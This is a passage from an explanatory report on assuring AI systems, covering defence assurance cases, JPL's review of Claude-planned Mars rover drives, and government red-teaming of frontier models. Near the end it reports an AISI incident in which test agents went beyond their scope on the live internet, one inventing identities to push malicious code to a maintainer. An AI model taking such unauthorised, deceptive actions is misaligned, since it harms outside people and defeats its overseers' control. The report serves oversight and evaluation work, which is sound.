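| Purchase | Contracting team | Make suppliers demonstrate competence and justify their use of third-party software |
| Development | Project team and developers | Keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and record where it came from |
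| Verification and validation | Project team and testers | Test across the intended conditions, including the edges, and show safe behaviour outside them |
| Handover | Responsible AI officers on both sides | Transfer accountability, with the new officer accepting the risk |
| Service | Operating organisation | Monitor the AI and its surroundings, and withdraw it if the risks become unacceptable |
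| Modification | Team making the change | Test old behaviour as well as new |
| Every year | Executive boards of the main defence organisations | Send a statement of ethical assurance to the ministry's second permanent secretary |

The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating that combines likelihood and impact. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. The responsible organisation, such as the Army or Navy, can approve moderate and minor risks itself.

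The rating describes the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is reasonable in principle, since nobody flies the drone without them. But an optimistic team that overstates how well the detector finds people may rate a severe risk as moderate. The project will then go to a lower level of approval, where it may receive less scrutiny.

The MOD requires teams to include the safety risks of AI in the wider safety case for the equipment, but it does not require a separate assurance case for every AI system. Teams should also provide evidence that their testing was sufficient. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, they may be able to argue that it adds no risk. They must not adopt AI if the assurance itself is too uncertain.

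The rules would probably cover the drone's new camera. They recommend training data from sensors like those on the final system. They also require teams to analyse any difference between the system they tested and the one in use, including differences in its inputs. A further rule requires new evidence of performance after "substantive" modifications to the equipment that hosts the AI. Its examples are processors and operating systems, so a hurried team might decide that it doesn't apply to a replacement camera.

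### Putting the directive into practice

JSP 936 describes its requirements as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, including Dstl, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure that governance exists but do not test or certify systems. MOD describes the work as at a formative stage. In their statements, the officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Some organisations also lack the expertise to judge what suppliers offer them.

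The progress report is the ministry's account of its own work, and it doesn't include the number of systems that the process approved, changed or stopped. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rules have altered any decision. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a paper on the practical difficulties of applying the directive. According to the abstract on Pulse Augur, a site that collects research papers, they worked from the wording of the directive's requirements, so their paper wasn't an audit of projects either.

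*Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of ethics discussion cards made with Dstl, describes the directive's second part as a risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public. The Defence AI Centre has published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry will expect from suppliers. The ministry must review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

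Contracts are another weak point. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that contracts do not yet turn the duty to monitor AI in service into specific requirements. It warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. If the drone's supplier keeps the detector's code and data to itself, the Army may be responsible for monitoring a component it cannot properly inspect. JSP 936 recommends that teams consider access to data and algorithms when they negotiate, but does not require them to obtain it.

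### A broader claim from Washington

In the United States, staff from CDAO, MITRE and APL published a similar approach in April 2025 in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. This is broader than the top claim in Dstl's templates, which is about safety. For example, a drone that never lands cannot land on a person, but it also fails to achieve its intended outcome.

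The framework has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, write the claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. In the second, they test, fix problems and test again until the people with a stake in the system accept the case. The third lasts as long as the system is in service. Monitoring, incidents and modifications can return the system to an earlier phase. The new camera would count as a modification, and the developers should have decided in the first phase how to handle one.

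Its strongest argument is that separate reviews can miss dangers. A security team may look for ordinary software weaknesses and find none, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may fail to check whether a printed pattern could deceive the robot's vision and make it move dangerously. A single case with one top claim gives somebody a reason to check, and it could also save time because developers would not have to repeat tests or rewrite reports for each office.

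Unlike JSP 936, the framework is a proposal and does not name the officials who must approve a system. It sets no thresholds for performance or risk, and leaves developers to set the criteria others will use to express their confidence. That flexibility lets it cover both an office assistant and a weapon, but a developer who chooses both the standard and the method of review is likely to pass. Kapusta and colleagues accept that the framework needs more detail before programmes can use it.

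### Where the evidence comes from

Even a well-organised assurance case is useless if testers can't obtain the evidence for it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs three federally funded centres, concentrated on this problem in an earlier roadmap, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020). *Trustworthy Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon's AI centre of the time once asked programmes to say whether they involved AI. None replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. A programme that doesn't acknowledge using AI is unlikely to plan special tests for it.

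The roadmap recommends that testers work out how a system makes decisions, so that they have a basis for predicting its behaviour in untested situations. To do this, they need legal rights to the decision software and its data. Suppliers' claims of commercial secrecy had already turned several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes. Porter and colleagues also want systems to record their own data during exercises and missions, which would provide evidence that no test range could.

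Some systems are too dangerous to test fully and too complicated to simulate convincingly. The roadmap proposes treating them like junior doctors, who first do low-risk work under supervision. The drone might begin by marking people on the operator's screen and recording where it would land, while the operator chooses the actual landing place. If the records showed good choices over many different flights, the Army could let it land by itself on empty ground, and later in busier places.

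This would give far more realistic evidence than staged trials, but while the operator flies the aircraft, nobody sees what would have happened if the drone had followed its own choice. The drone might have descended towards a clear spot, lost sight of a person at the edge of the picture and failed to correct itself. Some supervised landings under the drone's own control would still be necessary.

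Australia's defence laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Group, took a more administrative approach in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), which offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a plan for legal and ethical assurance. In the matrix, a team might list "drone lands on a bystander" with a planned remedy and the person responsible for it. A matrix is quicker to write than an assurance case and shows more clearly who has to act, but it would not by itself show why 299 trials are enough or that they depend on a particular camera.

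### Cases written to reach a yes

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to enter service, and the people paying them often do too. The writers can choose which claims to make, select favourable evidence and leave out awkward assumptions without writing anything false.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a conventional aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers. They had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe, and treated the case largely as paperwork.

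Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod inquiry criticised the project's independent adviser for not doing the job properly. AI makes the reviewer's job harder. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI research project, explains that it is difficult to find objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result, but guidelines differ even on how to structure a case. Auditors also need to understand both safety engineering and data science, and the MOD is short of such people. JSP 936 recommends but does not require independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects.

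Another remedy is to put the objections into the case. Bloomfield and colleagues call them defeaters and distinguish two kinds. The first is evidence that the claim about the detector is false, such as a trial in which the drone misses a child. The second is a reason to doubt the evidence for the claim, which may still be true. For example, the trials are poor evidence if all the volunteers wore bright safety vests. A reviewer can go further and try to prove that the drone is unsafe by writing a counter-case. Dstl's contractors held two workshops in 2020 at which specialists from the ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for such objections.

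This is probably the most useful of the remedies because it makes somebody responsible for finding fault. It works only if that person is free to raise objections that embarrass the project team. Otherwise, the team could fill the document with weak objections and rebut them all.

Teams can also state how confident they are. Suppose reviewers judge that each of the drone's four claims has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these doubts add up to 20%, leaving 80% confidence that all four are true. A further 10% chance that the trials do not represent flights in service would lower that figure to 70%. An official might reasonably refuse the case at that level, even if each claim had looked convincing on its own at 95%.

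The 10% is a judgement, though, and a sponsor could press for 2%. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence very much a research topic, and expect many teams to settle for a word such as "adequate". Even a rough number is useful because anyone who wants to change it must give a reason, and the reviewers can then ask for evidence.

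## JPL: checking AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a commercial AI model to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. They needed to know only whether those two routes were safe, whereas an assurance case for a drone has to cover every landing the drone may make. They already had ways to check a route, whether a person or an AI had planned it.

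JPL is NASA's only federally funded research and development center, and the California Institute of Technology runs it. NASA funds the mission, while JPL built the rover and operates it. Anthropic's model Claude planned the routes, and JPL's engineers checked them and sent the commands. JPL had a strong reason to check carefully because a mistake could have lost its own rover, although it would normally be a reason for doubt that the same laboratory tested the plans and decided to use them. The published accounts are less impartial, because Anthropic sells the model and JPL was seeking partnerships with AI and space companies, partly through a Rover Operations Center it opened on 10 December, the day of the second drive (JPL, 2025).

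### How people plan a drive

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026). If the rover sent a picture of a boulder ahead and a driver on Earth ordered it to stop, the order would arrive at least 8 minutes after the picture was sent. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it would travel about 12 metres in that time, or 74 metres at the longest delay.

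Human planners prepare each drive in advance. They study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, to keep the rover away from hazards. The planners use pictures from orbit and from the rover's own cameras, and they can mark "keepout zones" that the rover must not enter.

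The planners have to write and review the commands within a planning day. Vandi Verma, now JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, said in 2022 that a plan for three Martian days is harder because it has three times as many path segments to draw and evaluate, and because the planners cannot know exactly where the rover will be when the second day's drive begins.

JPL also has fewer people for this work than it used to. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robotic operations team lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, which it counts as 53.2% of the team. Because of budget cuts, the team could replace only 40% of them. A tool that drafts routes is attractive to such a team, but the team still needs people who can judge the routes.

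### What the model received and produced

For these drives, Claude analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers also supplied data and lessons from years of driving the rover. They used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, for the work.

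The model used this material to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to generate a continuous path with waypoints. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then reviewed it and proposed revisions. The review may remove some errors, but it is not an independent check, because a model that mistakes a patch of sand for rock once may well do so again.

JPL and Anthropic disagree about what the model saw. JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, while Anthropic says it had not seen the pictures taken at ground level. Anthropic's version is probably more exact, because JPL's own list of inputs includes only orbital images and slope data. The difference matters because orbital images leave out a lot of detail. A HiRISE map that JPL prepared for another purpose has pixels 50 centimetres wide, so a rock of that width fills a single pixel.

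### Commands and simulation

The model wrote its route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for an earlier pair of Mars rovers. This made the output much easier to check than advice in ordinary English, such as "Keep left of the ripples", which could describe many drives, because engineers can run a file of commands and see the one drive it describes.

The engineers ran the AI-planned drive on JPL's digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover that the team also uses for drives planned by people. JPL reports that they verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (the kind of readings a spacecraft sends about its own state) to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes the purpose more broadly, as checking the rover's projected positions and predicting hazards along the route.

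The half a million readings show how closely the engineers examined a simulated drive. They are not separate trials, and they all depend on the same map and the same assumptions about the ground. If the map shows firm soil where there is loose sand, the simulated wheels will grip, and every reading that depends on their grip will look normal.

JPL's planners made this kind of mistake themselves in 2024. Maimone and colleagues describe a slope of 15 to 20 degrees, named Summerland Trail, that the team expected to cross easily because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The planners eventually got the rover up by heading for the northern side, where rocks showed through, and by driving across the slope and backwards. A language model trained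 on their experience would probably have misjudged the slope too, and the digital twin could have corrected the error only if someone had already known how loose the soil was.

### What the reviewers changed

JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and mentions no changes to it. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In the one example it gives, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover drivers split that part of the route into more precise steps than the model had.

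The correction is small, and Anthropic has an interest in describing it that way, but it is the most informative detail in either account because the reviewers found the problem in pictures that the model had not received. A reviewer who saw only the orbital images given to the model might have approved the corridor as drawn. Giving the model the ground-level pictures next time might improve its routes, but the reviewers would then have less information that the model lacks to help them catch its mistakes.

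The engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time, but neither account gives measured times. The time saved would also depend on how carefully people kept reviewing the routes. After fifty good routes in a row, a tired planner may spend two minutes checking the fifty-first instead of twenty, and a short-staffed team would be under pressure to accept that.

### Hazard avoidance on the rover

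The last check took place on Mars, where Perseverance's navigation system, AutoNav, photographs the ground, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and steers around them between waypoints. AutoNav is much older than the experiment with Claude. ScienceAlert reported in an account of research from 2023 that the rover had already driven 700 metres without human review.

In its standard mode, AutoNav avoids obstacles whose shape the cameras can detect and keepout zones that people have marked. Visual odometry separately tracks features from one picture to the next to measure how far the rover has moved. If the wheels turn but the ground hardly shifts in the pictures, the rover is slipping, and it can stop and wait for instructions. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing possible paths from moment to moment during the drive of 10 December. AutoNav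 chose the exact path between the waypoints that the model had chosen.

A breakdown of Perseverance's driving by Maimone and colleagues puts about 75% in AutoNav, which steers around hazards, and 23% in a mode that simply follows the path sent from Earth. A bad waypoint would be much more dangerous in the second mode. Maimone and colleagues also say that the rover had done over 90% of its driving autonomously by December 2025, presumably using a broader definition of autonomy.

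People also set the limits within which AutoNav works. When the rover landed, AutoNav's maximum tilt was set at 16 degrees, based on how a test rover on Earth had performed in pure sand. This cautious limit ruled out all AutoNav driving for two months in 2024, when the rover reached steeper and rockier ground. Engineers then raised the limit after running many randomised simulations to check that performance would not suffer. They could not finish testing some new driving features because the motors from their full-size test rover were on loan to another experiment, so they installed the software with those features switched off.

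### What two drives show

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, the 1,707th and 1,709th Martian days of its mission. The second drive took two and a half hours. Both drives followed the planned routes.

The zero-failure calculation gives a success rate of at least 22%, with 95% confidence, for two successes in two trials. The 46 ten-metre segments are not independent, so they do not count as separate trials.

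The rover's visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time over the mission, but its failures cluster strongly. One 75-metre stretch, where the terrain was too bland for the software to find any features to track, produced 34 failures, or 42% of all those in over 42 kilometres of driving. That stretch made up less than 0.2% of the distance.

The 22% applies to the whole process, in which people corrected the route and AutoNav steered around any remaining hazards, rather than to the model alone. The model's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Neither drive lost the rover, but reviewers had to change at least one of the two plans. JPL could learn more on Earth by having the model plan routes for past drives and comparing them with the routes human planners chose. This would soon give a large sample, but where the model's route left the old tracks, nobody would know how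 soft the ground was.

### When checking the output is enough

JPL checked each route Claude planned with tools and people it already trusted. That was enough to decide whether to send two sets of commands, and JPL did not try to measure how often Claude plans a safe route. Runtime assurance on the X-62A also leaves the AI uncertified, but its monitor has to check each command in flight, while JPL had time to check the routes before the rover moved. Both kinds of check would still work after a change of model.

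The rover checks one of its own computers in a similar way. A fast commercial processor on board works out the rover's position by matching its pictures to an orbital map. The processor's memory is not protected against radiation, and JPL found at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold their contents. The rover therefore runs the calculation more than once and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. In February 2026 one run failed, the next two agreed, and the rover used the result. Repeating the calculation helps catch memory faults because they tend to differ from run to run, but it would not catch an error in the map.

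Three features of rover driving make JPL's approach practical. Engineers can simulate a route, to the extent that they know the terrain. They have hours to review it, because a late drive means slightly less science but seldom endangers anything. The rover can also usually stop safely, though by the time it detects that its wheels are slipping, it may already be stuck. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never drove again.

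The approach would not suit a fighter in a close turn, because there is no time for review and the aircraft cannot stop in the air. Other outputs allow time for review but are hard to check. Verma hopes that AI will search huge numbers of rover images and flag interesting features for scientists. A scientist could easily reject the dull rocks among ten that a model had flagged. But to find an important rock that the model had missed, someone would have to search the remaining images, which is the work the model was meant to save. JPL would instead need to measure the model's miss rate on a sample of images that people had already searched.

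### Later in 2026

NASA does not appear to have announced another drive planned by a language model. In October, Verma (2026) wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose routes that would guide AutoNav.

News reports about the rover's "AI" in 2026 can mislead because some refer to systems other than Claude. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world. Leong (2026), in *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making*, credits an onboard artificial intelligence system for the record, by which he means AutoNav. The two drives planned with Claude make up about 1% of that distance. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe a third system, the On Board Planner,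 which schedules the rover's activities to save time and energy but does not plan routes.

JPL's longer-term aim is drives of a kilometre or more. The position-finding software should help by letting the rover correct its estimate of where it is, but planners would find such a long route harder to review. In December they could compare the model's corridor with pictures taken from the ground. On a kilometre-long drive, the rover's cameras would show them the start of the route in detail, but for much of the rest they might have only the orbital images that the model had used.

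## Government testing of commercial frontier models

JPL could check each of Claude's routes because there were only two, but nobody can check every answer Claude gives the public. Testers therefore have to study the model and the safeguards around it. Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies build these models for all kinds of customers, and governments now test many that they neither designed nor ordered. The testers want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and how reliably the company's safeguards would prevent that.

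### What companies cannot test alone

When a model gives a confident, detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapons, its developer has no good way to check the answer, because the correct information is secret and the people who know it hold government security clearances. A correct answer could be a serious breach of security, while a wrong one might only waste a weapon-maker's time. Even an official who recognises a dangerous answer may be unable to tell the company what is dangerous about it, since the explanation would confirm the secret.

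Developers also have a commercial interest in finding their own products safe. Outside testers would help with this, but private ones would still lack the secret knowledge.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to make them reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that Anthropic and the NNSA were looking for safe ways to use Claude in top secret settings.

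NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. With help from NNSA and the department's national laboratories, Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

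Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other its data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these correctly, Anthropic revised its method, and the two repeated the cycle.

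NNSA tested Claude and checked the classifier's results, while Anthropic tested the classifier and deployed it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who paid for the work.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. If a share s of the prompts was concerning, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of them that it missed, so

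0.052 × s = 0.038, which gives s ≈ 0.73.

About three-quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were 300 in all, about 80 were benign. Zero false alarms on 80 benign prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 4%. To show that it is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed 2,995 benign prompts with none.

Anthropic also wrote the classifier and the test prompts, and it does not say whether the final scores came from prompts its developers had not already used to make improvements. TrojAI's testers withheld their models to avoid this doubt. Anthropic does call the results preliminary, and NNSA's check of the labels guards against one kind of error.

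### Ten thousand false alarms

False alarms matter here, as they do in a scan of public models for trojans, because the target is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

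In general, if π is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is this small, improving d hardly helps. Raising d to 100% would find five more dangerous conversations and leave the 10,000 false alarms. Cutting f to 0.01% would remove 9,000 of those false alarms. If f were really 4%, which Anthropic's test could barely rule out, the classifier would flag about 400,000 harmless conversations while catching the same 95 dangerous ones.

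At five minutes each, a person would need over 800 hours to read 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic instead has a second automatic step, which summarises several flagged conversations together to give more context. If this step dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the dangerous conversations, about 100 harmless conversations and 86 dangerous ones would remain, which a small team could read. The second step would also miss nine or ten dangerous conversations that the first had caught.

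Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, which soon exposed a weakness that the artificial prompts had not. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed the news. The second step correctly identified these as harmless. This distribution shift suggests that false alarms will tend to come in bursts, so an average over a quiet month could badly understate the number on a busy day.

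Anthropic says that the classifier works well on real traffic, but it has published no error rates for that traffic. In its best example, the classifier flagged some deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know about the classifier. The test was blind, but a careful spy would probably ask less obvious questions. The miss rate in real use is even harder to measure. In the example above, the five missed conversations are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 2 million on average to find one.

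### CAISI and its agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests several companies' models for several dangers, whereas NNSA's work covered one danger in one company's models. CAISI is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NIST renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after a presidential order of September 2026 required NIST to use the term "super intelligence". The centre leads unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

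On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their agreements in 2024 and since renegotiated them. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models.

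Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, a tester who has only the ordinary version learns a lot about the refusals but very little about the dangerous information the model could provide. That information becomes the main danger if someone later finds a way around the refusals, or steals the model and removes them. Testers therefore need the unprotected version to measure what the model could provide, and the ordinary version to measure the safeguards.

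Specialists from elsewhere in government can also take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so a cleared specialist can compare a model's answer with information that CAISI could not include in an ordinary test.

Developers can make such tests more productive by showing testers how the safeguards respond. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government red teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how each attempt did and refine the next. This access helps testers find weaknesses, but their success rate would probably overstate that of an outside attacker, who would not have the scores.

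CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download them. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its duties include looking for backdoors in foreign models. Unlike TrojAI's testers, it does not know how many backdoors the models contain.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

A different NIST division runs the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for measuring ordinary performance. AITE launched in July (NIST, 2026) and tests models on data that their developers cannot see. An organisation can submit a suitable dataset and a task to learn how leading models perform on that task, and a developer can submit a model to learn how it compares with others on the same data.

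NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes three initial tests, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE began with results from a single model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. It also plans to publish the uncertainty of each score, which many leaderboards leave out.

A hospital or police force could learn much more from such a test than from a public benchmark whose questions may already be in a model's training data. But participation is voluntary on both sides, and developers that expect a poor score can stay away, so a leaderboard may make the field look better than it is.

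### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its tests of dangerous capabilities in enough detail for outsiders to check which conclusions the results support. AISI tests models that companies may offer to the public, whereas Dstl advises the defence ministry on systems the ministry may field. The British government funds AISI, but the companies that build the models decide whether to release them.

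AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for them to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

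| Version | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals, which assume independent attempts, are wide because ten runs can establish little about a success rate. The April result of three successes in ten is reasonably compatible with any true rate between 7% and 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur roughly 1 time in 40. If it were 65%, three or fewer would occur about as rarely.

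The first two intervals overlap widely, so the apparent doubling could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would have had six or more of the nine successes in the 20 attempts by chance about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI would need about 96 attempts to measure a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. It allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model processes), so 96 attempts could use nearly 10 billion.

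Ten runs are much more informative about whether an attack is possible at all, because a single success proves that it is. But ten failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

The average number of steps completed uses more of the data because it includes progress in unfinished attempts. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Scores were still rising when attempts reached the token limit, so AISI expects that a larger token budget would have raised them. A success rate from this test therefore needs to be reported with the token budget.

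The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute plans to build ranges with monitoring and defenders, partly because the current ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

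AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a new trend or a one-off jump.

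### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 attempts with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

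AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates it from the institute's other systems. The institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents went beyond the intended scope of the test, which nothing enforced. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

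AISI had no monitor built to watch these runs, whereas the X-62A's engineers had assumed that an agent might do anything and put a monitor between it and the controls. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but this only partly explains the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

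Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside the test's scope, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These proportions can't be treated as failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. The figures show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

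The shared material may also have affected the cyber scores, since an agent that finds another agent's work is no longer working from scratch. Better containment would therefore make the measurements more reliable as well as protect outsiders.

AISI has promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing past evaluations and intends to have METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, review the incident. A model tested without internet access may look less capable than it is, because a real attacker would have that access. A simulated internet could help if AISI can make it realistic enough.

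### Access by permission

All this testing depends on the companies' cooperation, except for tests of open-weight models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary framework and states that it creates no mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A company can therefore decline a test, or release a model after a bad result. Companies that cooperate voluntarily share things a reluctant company might withhold, such as versions of models without safeguards. But relying on voluntary access also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they judge.

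CAISI's position is insecure. It has no permanent basis in law, though the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill in June that would establish a similar centre at NIST. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, although he had given up his shares in the company. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern, but many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

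Testers also have little time. Under the executive order, companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, and testers have to set up their experiments, run them and interpret the results in that period. Anthropic says that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. Results also go out of date quickly. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested were only about a month apart, so a careful study of the first might have described a model that its developer had already replaced.

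### Secret benchmarks

The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the test secret makes sense because a published test could help attackers and would let developers train their models on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for mistakes.

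A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe foreign models. Publication did not stop altogether, since NIST's website lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measurements. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

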